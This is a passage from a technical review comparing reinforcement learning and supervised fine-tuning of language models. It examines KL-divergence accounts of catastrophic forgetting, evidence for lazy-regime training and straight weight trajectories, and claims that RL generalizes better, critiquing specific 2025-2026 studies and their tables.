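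A single KL value also doesn't show which abilities are at risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly damaged instruction following, mathematics and coding, the abilities that had improved most when the developers turned the pretrained models into assistants. Across tests, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. These correlations are somewhat inflated because both quantities are calculated from the assistant's score before fine-tuning.

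### Two apparent counterexamples

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL model that diverged more from the starting model than an SFT model did, yet kept more of its older abilities. The researchers trained both models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and identified which attention heads mattered for answering them. The RL model kept about 68% of the heads that had mattered in the starting model, and the SFT model kept about 52%. The researchers suggest that preserving these heads may explain retention better than KL divergence does.

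This apparent exception doesn't test the law as Shenfeld and colleagues state it, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the older tasks, not the new one. Their RL run also began from the SFT model, so its distance from the original model includes whatever SFT had already changed. They report no KL values, so the size of the difference is unknown, and they studied only one model.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* reports three models that drifted almost equally far from the starting model but forgot different amounts. Qwen3-0.6B-Base was trained on school mathematics and tested on general knowledge and truthfulness. An aggressive SFT run had a drift of 0.01093 and kept 83% of the starting model's score on those tests. A model distilled on-policy from that SFT model had a drift of 0.01092 and kept 95%. An RL run had a slightly larger drift, 0.01098, and kept 99%.

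This study measures drift as the maximum mean discrepancy between the words in two sets of partial answers. Two models can use similar words while giving them quite different probabilities, so equal drift doesn't imply equal KL. The study ran each method once, on a very small model with LoRA adapters. The aggressive SFT run also lowered accuracy on the new task, from 44.8% to 42.0%, so the models weren't matched on what they had learned. The result is a good reason to distrust word-based measures of drift, but it has little bearing on KL.

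### From the new task to the older ones

A divergence measured on the older tasks has a firmer connection to forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the change in average reward on an older task is at most

B · √(H·D/2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL per token on that task's prompts, in the base-to-tuned direction. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and answers have up to 100 tokens, a D of 0.0002 limits the loss to ten percentage points. At a D of 0.02 the limit is 100 points, so it rules out nothing. The bound also works in one direction only. A small divergence on the older task guarantees little forgetting, but a large one may be harmless, for instance if the model has only changed its wording.

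The law replaces D, the divergence on the older task, with a divergence on the new task, which works only if the two divergences rise together. For a small weight change Δ, each is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, with a different Fisher matrix F for each task. Suppose a model has two weights, which move by a and b, and the KL is ½(100a² + b²) on the new task and ½(a² + 100b²) on the older one. Moving the first weight by 0.01 or the second by 0.1 gives the same KL on the new task, 0.005. On the older task, the first change gives a KL of 0.00005 and the second gives 0.5, which is 10,000 times as much.

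The law can therefore hold only where training methods tend to move the weights in directions that affect both tasks in similar proportions. That is plausible in a small network whose tasks share every layer and output, but it isn't guaranteed in a large model with thousands of abilities.

Two theoretical studies identify other influences on forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) mathematically analyzes the two-peaked model that Chen and colleagues simulated. Let β be the share of probability the model places on the old peak. If SFT uses only new data and the peaks don't overlap, its loss includes the term −ln(1 − β), which is lowest at β = 0. Minimizing the loss therefore removes the old peak, even if the model had described it perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from the old peak, the loss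 is lowest at β = λ, so the old peak survives.

RL also preserves the old peak when its target includes that peak. It shifts the old peak's position only to the extent that the old and new peaks overlap, and this shift shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between them. A divergence measured only on new data reflects neither the overlap nor the share of old data. Like the simulation, the model is also weak in that it puts old and new skills in one distribution.

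Liang and colleagues explain how drift toward a teacher's preferred wording causes errors on an older task. Their classifier picks the output with the highest score. If SFT raises the score of one way of saying yes a lot and one way of saying no only a little, and these changes carry over to an older task, the classifier can answer yes when no is correct. They prove that SFT causes such errors over a limited stretch of training, even in a model that made none before.

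The proof requires the teacher's preference to be stronger for one meaning than for the other. Equally strong preferences would also move the model away from π0, but the theorem wouldn't then guarantee forgetting. This suggests that forgetting depends on more than the size of the divergence. Liang and colleagues cite ParityMNIST as motivation, but the theorem doesn't cover either of its SFT datasets, because both treat even and odd digits alike. One dataset uses a single label for each parity, and the other uses two equally common labels for each.

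### Separating cause from correlation

A KL penalty directly discourages the divergence that the law links to forgetting, so adding one roughly tests whether that divergence causes forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on five recent image-and-text tasks in a row, from medical questions to navigation. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 59.3% right after GRPO training on each task and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With a KL penalty on the current task's prompts, accuracy went from 58.7% to 52.2%, so the penalty reduced forgetting in this model. Across three model sizes, however, the penalty reduced initial learning and did not consistently improve final accuracy. Accuracy fell more with SFT than with GRPO, with or without the penalty, dropping from 62.8% to 40.3%.

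Results with SFT are equally uneven. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added a penalty while training on the news stories, Qwen 2.5 7B's instruction-following score rose from 65.8% to 69.8%, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 68.1% to 64.9%. In Scholz and colleagues' translation experiment, the penalty recovered little of what the model had lost. These are imperfect tests because a penalty may reduce the divergence less than intended, but they make it unlikely that lowering KL on the new task is enough by itself to prevent forgetting.

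A better test would compare the two methods at the same divergence. Researchers could train copies of one language model, some with SFT and others with RL, adjusting the penalty and the stopping point until both groups had the same accuracy and the same base-to-tuned KL on the new task. If the RL-trained models still forgot less over several seeds, something other than this KL would have to explain the difference.

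The opposite test would compare two runs with equal accuracy and equal KL on the new task but different divergence elsewhere. For example, researchers could take two otherwise identical runs and, in one, penalize divergence from the starting model on a broad set of unrelated prompts. If that run forgot much less, it would suggest that high KL on the new task usually accompanies forgetting but doesn't cause it, and developers could prevent much of the forgetting without lowering that KL.

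Luo and colleagues tested a method that discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Compared with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, it learned each new task about equally well (69.7% and 70.1%) and diverged much less on the earlier ones. Its average accuracy fell by about 2 points over the sequence of tasks, while GSPO's fell by 14. The comparison would settle whether divergence on earlier tasks predicts forgetting if the two methods also had equal KL divergence on each new task.

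## Whether reinforcement learning stays in the lazy regime

RL often moves a language model's weights by only about a thousandth of their total norm, but even a small movement can take a model out of the lazy regime if its gradients change quickly. In the lazy regime, the first-order formula around the starting weights predicts the model's outputs, so gradients from the starting model alone determine how training on one prompt affects every other prompt, including those from older tasks. No published study appears to have made the most direct measurements of whether RL stays in this regime. Most of the evidence is about how straight a path the weights follow, which is a different property.

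### What would show laziness

Let f(x) be the model's output on input x. The tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

and a small training step on x′ changes the output on x in proportion to it. In lazy training the gradients hardly change, so the kernel at the end of the run is nearly the same as at the start. Researchers can check this by computing the kernel for a fixed set of inputs at several checkpoints.

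The model's internal representations should also stay stable, because the gradient depends on them. For example, the gradient of a token's score with respect to that token's weights in the last layer is the representation that the last layer receives.

The most complete test uses the formula to predict the change in each output, multiplying the starting model's gradient by the change in the weights over the whole run. It then compares the predicted changes with the actual ones. This needs only two checkpoints, so researchers could apply it to many RL models that are already public.

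### The earlier result for SFT

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran these tests on SFT in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. A prompt turned each task into filling a blank, such as completing "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible" after a film review.

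Malladi and colleagues counted the first-order formula as holding if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They counted the gradients as stable if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2. A classifier built from the starting model's kernel also had to reach 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed. The thresholds are generous, since a typical kernel entry could almost triple and still pass. Malladi and colleagues say they picked them by hand for ease of presentation.

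They also proved that fine-tuning becomes lazy as networks get wider if the pretrained model already comes close to solving the prompted task, and so has little left to learn. On one task, sorting news stories by topic, the kernel classifier did well but fine-tuning with Adam wasn't lazy. They attribute this to the fairly high learning rate, which their search selected because it gave the best accuracy.

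Later work extends the idea to larger models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation when training keeps the model close to its starting point. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested single updates to one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using 100 factual statements. The first-order formula accurately predicted the change in the target token's score for steps of length up to 0.01, but failed for very large steps. Neither result covers the hundreds of successive steps in an RL run.

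### Kernels and representations during RL

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, comes closest to a kernel measurement. He derives how one RL step changes the model's log-probabilities. Each sampled token contributes in proportion to its answer's reward and to the kernel. The formula uses the kernel at the current step, so it doesn't assume that the kernel is constant, but he doesn't report how the kernel changes over a run. Others assume that it stays fixed, as *TraPO* (2025) does in its analysis of GRPO, citing theory about very wide networks.

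Two of Tomihari's experiments are still relevant to the question. In one, a GRPO run on Pythia-2.8B, he tracked what fraction of its total displacement each group of weights had covered as training progressed. The last layer, which turns representations into token scores, approached its total displacement faster than the other groups. If every weight had moved in a straight line at constant speed, all the groups would have covered the same fraction at each point.

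He also tried training only the last layer first. That stage barely raised the reward, but the model then learned faster in the GRPO stage than it did with ordinary GRPO. In a lazy model, a first stage that hardly changes the outputs should hardly affect how fast the model learns in the second. The speed-up therefore suggests the first stage changed the kernel. But average reward is a coarse measure, and the outputs may have changed in ways it didn't reflect.

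The strongest direct evidence for laziness in RL comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared the representations of trained models with those of the starting model. The RL model scored 0.94 for agreement and the SFT model 0.56. A lazy run should score near 1, as RL did. The learning rate wasn't unusually low, since all their RL runs on language models used at least 1×10⁻⁵. But the measure ignores any overall rotation or rescaling of the representations. Tomihari splits the kernel into a term for how similar two representations are and another for how the representations respond to changes in the weights, and the score doesn't measure the second term. It also comes from text unrelated to the training task, where the representations probably change least. The SFT result is easier to interpret, because representations that had changed this much can't have left the gradients nearly constant.

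### Straight lines in weights and outputs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, report that RL with verifiable rewards moves weights along nearly straight lines. They took checkpoints from 12 RL runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. For each weight that changed, they fitted a straight line to its value over time and recorded the R² of each fit.

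They did the same for outputs. The starting model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and the researchers measured the log-probability that each later checkpoint assigned to every token in those solutions. The log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while those of tokens in arithmetic hardly changed. Log-probabilities that changed more tended to follow straighter lines.

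The four RL runs in the table started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The last row is a calculation added for comparison, which the next part explains.

| Run | Learning rate | Median R², weights | Weights with R² above 0.7 | Median R², tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.845 | 79% | 0.831 |
| GRPO | 1×10⁻⁵ | 0.835 | 76% | 0.783 |
| GRPO, SGD instead of Adam | — | 0.810 | 73% | 0.768 |
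| Reinforce++ | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.732 | 71% | 0.758 |
| SFT | 1×10⁻³ | 0.426 | 26% | 0.344 |
| Driftless random walk | — | about 0.44 | about 25% | about 0.44 |

The paths were also straight under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has neither Adam's rescaling nor, as used here, its running averages, so Adam can't be what straightens them. Raising the learning rate tenfold didn't bend them either, although it made training less stable and lowered accuracy on one competition test from about 42% to 32%.

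The SFT comparison is much weaker because that run used another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a learning rate a thousand times higher than in most of the RL runs. At that rate, Adam can move a typical weight by its entire value in fewer than 20 steps, so the result provides little evidence about SFT at ordinary settings.

### How straight a random walk looks

An R² near 0.4 is not evidence that a weight follows a linear trend, because random walks produce similar values. A weight that moves up or down at random at every step still tends to end up some distance from where it began, and a straight line fits part of that movement. For long random walks of this kind, the median R² is about 0.44, and about a quarter of walks have an R² above 0.7. The weights in the SFT run had almost exactly the same median and the same share above 0.7. This doesn't show that SFT moved them at random, since weights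 that move quickly and then level off also get a low R².

The RL results do pass this check. In every run, far more than a quarter of the weights had an R² above 0.7, so there must have been a persistent drift. The drift need not have been far larger than the random movement, because a steady drift totaling 1.5 to 2 times the typical distance of the random movement gives a median R² of about 0.8.

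Wang and colleagues report that single gradients have a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of movement, so the drift in each step is small compared with the noise. If every step had length 1 and a component of 0.03 in that direction, the drift would take about 1,100 steps to grow as large as the accumulated noise.

### A single direction for each weight matrix

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, find an even straighter path by looking at whole weight matrices. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps and saved every checkpoint. For each matrix, they identified the one fixed pattern of changes that best accounts for its movement over time, then measured how far the matrix had moved along it. A straight line fitted this distance with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. They call the path "rank-1" because it follows one pattern,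 but that pattern can be a full-rank matrix, so the result doesn't conflict with the full-rank updates that other studies found.

Random movement is even harder to rule out here. If millions of weights take independent random steps with no drift, the best single pattern matches whatever movement has accumulated, and the distance along it grows smoothly, like the first quarter of a sine wave. A straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.96. Adding a drift only two-thirds as large as the accumulated noise raises the R² to 0.98.

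In the same walk, the first pattern would account for about 84% of the variation in the top five. In the matrix that Wei and colleagues show as representative, it accounted for 81.4%, slightly less than pure noise would produce.

Their forecasts are better evidence of a real drift. They extended the line for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to step 500 using only the first 75 steps. The resulting model scored 71.6% on the MATH test, and the fully trained model scored 71.5%. Extending a purely random movement should not help. However, most of the gain had appeared by the forecast for step 100, which scored 67.8%, compared with 48.2% for the starting model. Extending the forecast from step 100 to step 500 added less than four points.

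Forecasts also break down when extended too far. For Qwen3-8B-Base, extrapolating from the first 50 steps gave 86.2% at step 400 and 22.7% at step 1,000. The first-order formula may fail that far from the starting weights. A simpler possibility is that the extrapolation multiplied a small early error in the direction by 20, along with the rest of the update.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, dispute the linearity itself. They fitted lines to the first ten checkpoints of RL runs and used those lines to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² was below zero, which means the forecast was less accurate than the average of the five actual values.

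The test is stricter than fitting a line to a complete run, because values change little over five checkpoints and a small error can exceed that change. Chen, Qian and colleagues also recalculated the leading pattern at each checkpoint, whereas Wei and colleagues held it fixed, and a pattern that rotates is harder to forecast.

It isn't clear that modeling the curvature helps much. Chen, Qian and colleagues trained a nonlinear predictor and cut the compute used for RL by about 37.5%. But when Wei and colleagues replaced their straight line with a neural network, accuracy at step 500 rose only from 71.6% to 72.1%, and at some earlier steps it was slightly lower.

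### Straight paths with changing gradients

Suppose the weights really did follow a perfectly straight line. The gradients could still change along the way, as in the earlier two-weight model, where f = 10,000·a·b, with a starting at 0.01 and b at 0. Let both weights rise by 0.02 at constant speed. Each weight then has an R² of exactly 1. If s is the fraction of the run completed, the output is

f = 2s + 4s²

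and a straight line fits this curve with an R² of 0.97. By the standards of these studies, both the weights and the output are strikingly linear. Yet the first-order formula predicts a final output of 2, and the actual value is 6. An R² of 0.8 for token log-probabilities leaves room for even larger errors.

Lazy training can follow a curved path, because even when a model is exactly linear in its weights, the weights will change direction during training if it learns one feature before another. So the nonlinear paths that Chen, Qian and colleagues found don't count against lazy training, and a straight path wouldn't be enough to establish it.

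One measurement by Wang and colleagues does come closer to the first-order formula. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so when both change, the change in its output is

ΔW·x + W·Δx + ΔW·Δx

In the layer they show, the last term, which the first-order formula leaves out, stayed very small. Most of the change came from W·Δx, the effect of changes in earlier layers. This is evidence for the lazy regime, but it covers only a single multiplication. It doesn't test attention or the network's other nonlinear operations, or whether Δx depends linearly on the weights.

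### A theorem that starts from laziness

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the straight paths. Let p be the model's accuracy and σ = √(p(1 − p)) the standard deviation of its 0-or-1 rewards. Let v be the average of ∇log π(y) over the starting model's successful answers, with the gradient taken at the starting weights. If δ = θ − θ0 is the change in the weights so far, the theorem states that the GRPO gradient g obeys

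‖g − (p/σ)·v‖ ≤ (1/σ)·(‖K_S‖ + 2κ)·‖δ‖ + (2CL/σ)·‖δ‖²

K_S measures how much the gradients of different successful answers vary, κ limits how fast each answer's gradient can change as the weights move, L is the largest gradient at the start, and C is a curvature constant. The version of GRPO in the proof has no clipping or KL penalty.

As long as the weights have moved only a little, the gradient points roughly along v, so RL keeps pushing toward whatever the starting model's successes have in common. The strength of the push, p/σ, rises from 0.5 at 20% accuracy to 2 at 80%, so plain gradient ascent would move the weights in a straight line but not at a constant speed.

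The theorem's main assumption is that the gradient of every answer's log-probability stays close to its starting value. This amounts to assuming that RL is lazy, so the theorem can't show that it is. Wang and colleagues support the assumption by citing Malladi and colleagues, who studied SFT on small classification datasets and found lazy behavior in only some of the tasks. Wang and colleagues don't report κ for any of their RL runs.

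The theorem's assumption is also stricter than ordinary laziness. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C start with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and B and C are correct. The model's weights are the answers' scores, so the scores are exactly linear in the weights. But the gradient of an answer's log-probability depends on all three probabilities, so it changes as they do. By the time policy gradient reaches 90% accuracy, the gradient of B's log-probability has changed by 74% of its original length. The assumption has failed badly, yet the policy gradient's direction has turned by only about 6 degrees. A nearly straight path is therefore weak evidence for the assumption, even when the theorem predicts the path correctly.

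The theorem also doesn't explain why RL would follow a straighter path than SFT. In SFT on a fixed dataset, the update is the average of ∇log π(y) over the given answers. If each of these gradients stays within κ‖δ‖ of its starting value, their average does too. The same assumption therefore guarantees a constant direction for SFT, by an even simpler argument. Any difference would have to come from how far each method moves the model or how noisy its steps are.

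### On-policy sampling, noise and small steps

On-policy sampling plays little part in this explanation. The direction v depends only on the starting model's answers, so SFT on the correct ones begins in the same direction. If the RL gradient stayed near v for the whole run, drawing new answers during training would make little difference. But in the experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues, reusing the starting model's answers caused severe forgetting, and drawing new ones each epoch largely prevented it. Those results are hard to reconcile with a nearly constant gradient, unless the harm came from repeating the answers.

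Wang and colleagues credit noisy rewards instead. Rewarding whole answers penalizes the correct steps in failed solutions, but they argue that such errors mostly cancel out over many training steps, leaving only the most common patterns of success. To test this, they added noise to SFT in two ways. One version flipped the sign of the loss for randomly chosen tokens. The other flipped it for whole answers and also cut each answer off at a random point. The median R² of the weights rose from 0.426 to 0.582 in the first version and 0.568 in the second. It fell again with more noise, as expected if the weights' movement becomes closer to a random walk.

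The experiment shows that SFT paths can become straighter without on-policy data. It doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because flipping signs also shrinks the average gradient. Flipping the sign on a quarter of the tokens halves it. The model then learns more slowly and may still be heading in its initial direction when the run ends. An SFT run with less learning per step and no added noise would separate the two effects. Even the noisy runs remained well below the typical RL values.

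Wang and colleagues reject small steps as the main cause of the straight paths, since the paths stayed straight at ten times the usual learning rate and even for weights that changed by more than 5%. This is a reasonable argument about straightness, though their highest RL rate was still a hundred times lower than the SFT rate. It doesn't apply to laziness, because the first-order formula's accuracy depends directly on how far the weights move, and released SFT models have often moved more than a hundred times as far as RL models. If RL is lazier in practice, the smaller movement is the simplest explanation.

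RL probably becomes less regular late in a long run. Wang and colleagues found that weights stop following straight lines near entropy collapse, the point at which the model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. They can't tell which causes the other. The bend in the weights is more suggestive of a run leaving the lazy regime than the collapse is, because token scores that keep growing linearly will also eventually make a model almost certain of its answers. Forecasting the outputs from earlier checkpoints gave an average accuracy of 46.7% on four tests, compared with 44.8% from continuing to train, so the later steps had apparently turned away from a useful direction.

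A fair test would train the same model with SFT and RL until both had moved the weights equally far, then check how well the starting gradients predict each model's outputs. If the predictions were equally accurate for both, RL's apparent laziness would be a result of moving the weights less. If they were more accurate for RL, repeating the SFT run on the model's own answers would test whether on-policy data accounts for the difference.

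## Whether staying close explains better generalization

RL has a reputation for generalizing better than SFT, and several papers link this to its closeness to the starting model. This claim often conflates keeping old abilities, such as following instructions after training on mathematics, with applying a new skill under changed conditions, such as playing a card game with new card values. Closeness should help a model keep old abilities, since a model that never changes forgets nothing. It isn't obvious why closeness would help a model apply a new skill, since learning the skill requires the model to change. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many comparisons of SFT and RL focus on retention rather than the new skill.

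### New rules in a card game and on a map

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which takes both text and images, on two tasks. GeneralPoints is the card game described earlier, in which the face cards change value between training and test. V-IRL is a navigation task in which the model follows written directions through real streets. It turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", in training and by relative direction, such as "slightly left", in the test. The prompt always states the current rule, and both tasks have a text version and an image version.

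The researchers also tested changes in appearance. They trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones, and separately trained it on routes in New York and tested it in cities around the world. After an initial SFT stage, one copy of the model continued with SFT and another switched to PPO, with equal compute. The table gives the accuracy of both copies under the changed conditions.

| Task | What changed | After initial SFT | More SFT | RL |
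|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Values of face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | Values of face cards | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Names of directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | Names of directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, images | Color of suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, images | City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved and SFT got worse in every row, but the size of the change varies a lot. With new card values, RL gained only 3 to 4 points. The test in new cities has just 18 routes, so SFT's decline there is a single route, while RL went from 3 routes to 14. Under the training conditions, SFT clearly failed in the image version of the card game. Chu and colleagues ran SFT ten more times on it, varying the learning rate and which parts of the model were trained, and no run exceeded 30%.

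SFT scores 1.3% in text navigation, which is worse than choosing at random among the six allowed actions. A model that had only forgotten how to navigate would do better. The score looks more like the result of still answering "northeast" when the prompt requires "slightly left".

Some of RL's advantage may come from feedback. In the RL runs, the model received a message from a checker when its answer was wrong and could try again. RL gained about 0.5 points on the new rule with one attempt per card game, and 6.0 points with ten. But SFT's accuracy on the new rule still fell even when its training data included mistakes and the checker's messages.

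RL also needed SFT first. Every run that applied RL directly to the original Llama model failed because the model wrote rambling answers from which the checker couldn't extract a solution. The initial SFT stage taught it the answer format. Too much SFT also caused problems, since RL couldn't recover from a checkpoint that already scored below 1% on the new direction names. The experiment therefore supports RL from a suitable starting point, but it didn't measure how far the models moved from that point, so it can't show that staying close explains the better generalization.

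### Models that keep playing by the old rule

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game with an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. They added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and tested it with new names for the four moves. After SFT on bare answers, Llama won 71% of card games under the training rule and none when the face cards counted as 5 or 7. When the prompt stated a new rule but the answers were graded by the old one, it won 68%. The model could still play, but it ignored the rule stated in the prompt, which had never changed during training.

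The researchers then varied the rule from one training example to the next, for instance by counting the face cards as 7, 8 and 9. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with worked reasoning. These are Llama's results in the card game:

| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
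| SFT, answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT, reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT, reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

Training on varied rules taught the model to read the card values, but only training on reasoning let it handle larger numbers. In this card game, SFT on reasoning beat RL even without varied rules, except with five cards. In Sokoban, Llama solved only 21% to 43% of puzzles with renamed moves after SFT on reasoning alone, but at least 95% when the training prompts also varied the names.

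The reasoning examples used for SFT came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each game with RL, so the result doesn't show that SFT would do as well without RL. Their RL baseline was also weak in Sokoban, where Llama reached only 43% under the training rule, compared with 99% for SFT on reasoning. Still, SFT's apparent memorization depended heavily on the content of the training examples.

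### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both generalization and distance. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems with either GRPO or SFT. The SFT data were correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, with one dataset generated in its long-reasoning mode and another in its direct-answer mode. To measure distance, they projected the model's internal representations onto their two main directions of variation and tracked how far the average position moved.

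| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tests | Representation shift on non-reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | 0 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| SFT, direct answers | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 | 113.7 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 36.9 |

RL did best in every group. The averages for other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine) are recalculated from the individual scores, because the paper's printed average for RL (60.0) doesn't match them. The non-reasoning tests mostly measure old abilities, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, so SFT's losses there are largely forgetting. The long-reasoning SFT model scored 2.3% on a test of spotting false statements, probably because the grader couldn't read most of its answers.

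RL also stayed closer in its outputs. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.084 on mathematics problems and 0.019 on instruction following, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for the model trained with SFT on direct answers. Huan and colleagues looked up where each token in each fine-tuned model's answers ranked among the starting model's predictions. The average shift in rank was about 1 for RL and 10.6 for the same SFT model.

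They interpret this as evidence that RL transfers better because it changes the model less. But SFT used a learning rate fifty times higher than RL's (5×10⁻⁵ versus 1×10⁻⁶), so we would expect SFT to move the model much further even if distance had nothing to do with transfer.

The distances don't match the transfer results well, either. RL and SFT on long reasoning shifted the representations by nearly the same amount on the non-reasoning tests, yet RL gained 7.5 points and SFT lost 24.6. SFT on direct answers shifted them about three times as far but lost less, 16.7 points.

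The paper also reports a representation shift and a transfer score for fourteen released models. The transfer score is the relative gain on other tests divided by the relative gain in mathematics. RL models usually have smaller shifts and better transfer than SFT models. But the relation almost disappears within each group, where the rank correlation between a small shift and good transfer to non-reasoning tests is below 0.2 for both the eight SFT models and the six RL models. Two of the SFT models, S1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, both have a shift of 7.5, but their transfer scores are −36.8 and −6.7. The groups are small and the models have different starting points, so the correlations can't rule out a moderate effect. But if distance were the main cause of the difference in transfer, some of its effect should be visible within the groups.

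### Longer training and more answers

Ren and colleagues suspected that some SFT runs had stopped too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long reasoning and, like Huan and colleagues, found weak transfer. They then continued for eight epochs with the same peak learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. Scores in other subjects typically dipped, recovered and rose above the starting model's. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following rose from 64.2% to 68.9%. If the longer run also moved the model further from its starting point, as longer runs usually do, generalization improved as distance grew.

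The content of the solutions also mattered. Long worked solutions to Countdown puzzles raised the same model's science score to 53.0%, although Countdown involves no science. Solutions from NuminaMath, a public mathematics dataset of uneven quality, lowered it to 38.4%. Weaker models gained little or nothing from long reasoning and tended to copy its length. Training for too long can also lower scores, as sixteen epochs at a doubled, constant learning rate did broadly, including in mathematics.

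Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suggest that the amount of data explains RL's better generalization. Their GRPO run sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, whereas SFT usually trains on one. On twelve reasoning and knowledge tests outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.8 before training and 43.8 after RL. SFT on one correct answer per question from the RL-trained model reached 38.7. SFT on about 138,000 answers, as many as RL had used, reached 43.7.

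More than 70% of those 138,000 answers were wrong, but Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions still contain useful steps. They also found that training repeatedly on fewer distinct answers, with the same amount of compute, gave worse results. A mixture in which a tenth of the answers came from Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 44.4, but its lead over RL was only about one standard error. Training on answers from Qwen3-14B alone gave 36.7.

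So answers close to the model's own worked much better than a stronger model's, as the closeness account would predict. Formatting probably explains part of that difference. In the experiment with one answer per question, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored about 1% on two multiple-choice tests, far below chance. Without those two tests, its average is 41.7 and RL's is 44.7, so the gap shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0. As in the card game, the SFT data came from a model that had been through RL, so SFT matched RL here by learning from that model.

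### Hard questions and unfamiliar strategies

RL also learns from different questions than SFT, since GRPO skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Lu, Feng and colleagues argue in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) that this filter explains much of RL's advantage. They had a Qwen2.5-VL model answer each training question eight times and sorted the questions into easy (all correct), medium (some correct) and hard (none correct). They ran SFT on equal numbers of each, with the same learning rate and number of steps. The training task was to name the object in a photograph, and the tests used artworks and unusually difficult photographs.

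| SFT data, 7B model | Ordinary photographs | Artworks | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Models learned the task equally well from medium and hard questions, but training on the hard ones lowered accuracy on artworks by 14 points. Lu and colleagues also report that SFT without the hard questions generalized better than GRPO. Hard questions had a much weaker effect when the task was to locate a described object, changing the 7B model's accuracy on new datasets by at most a point. Some hard photographs may also have had wrong or ambiguous labels, which would themselves hurt training.

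This explanation overlaps with closeness, because hard questions probably also move the model further. By the earlier lemma on filtering, the less often the starting model gets a question right, the larger the KL divergence required to learn it. Separating the two explanations would require hard questions that a model learns with little movement, or easy ones that it learns with a lot.

After SFT, Gemma forgot more broadly than Qwen, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* attributes to Gemma's poorer match with the teacher, Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen even did better after SFT than after RL. The effects of RL didn't transfer reliably, since RL on the same mathematics data moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many other tests.

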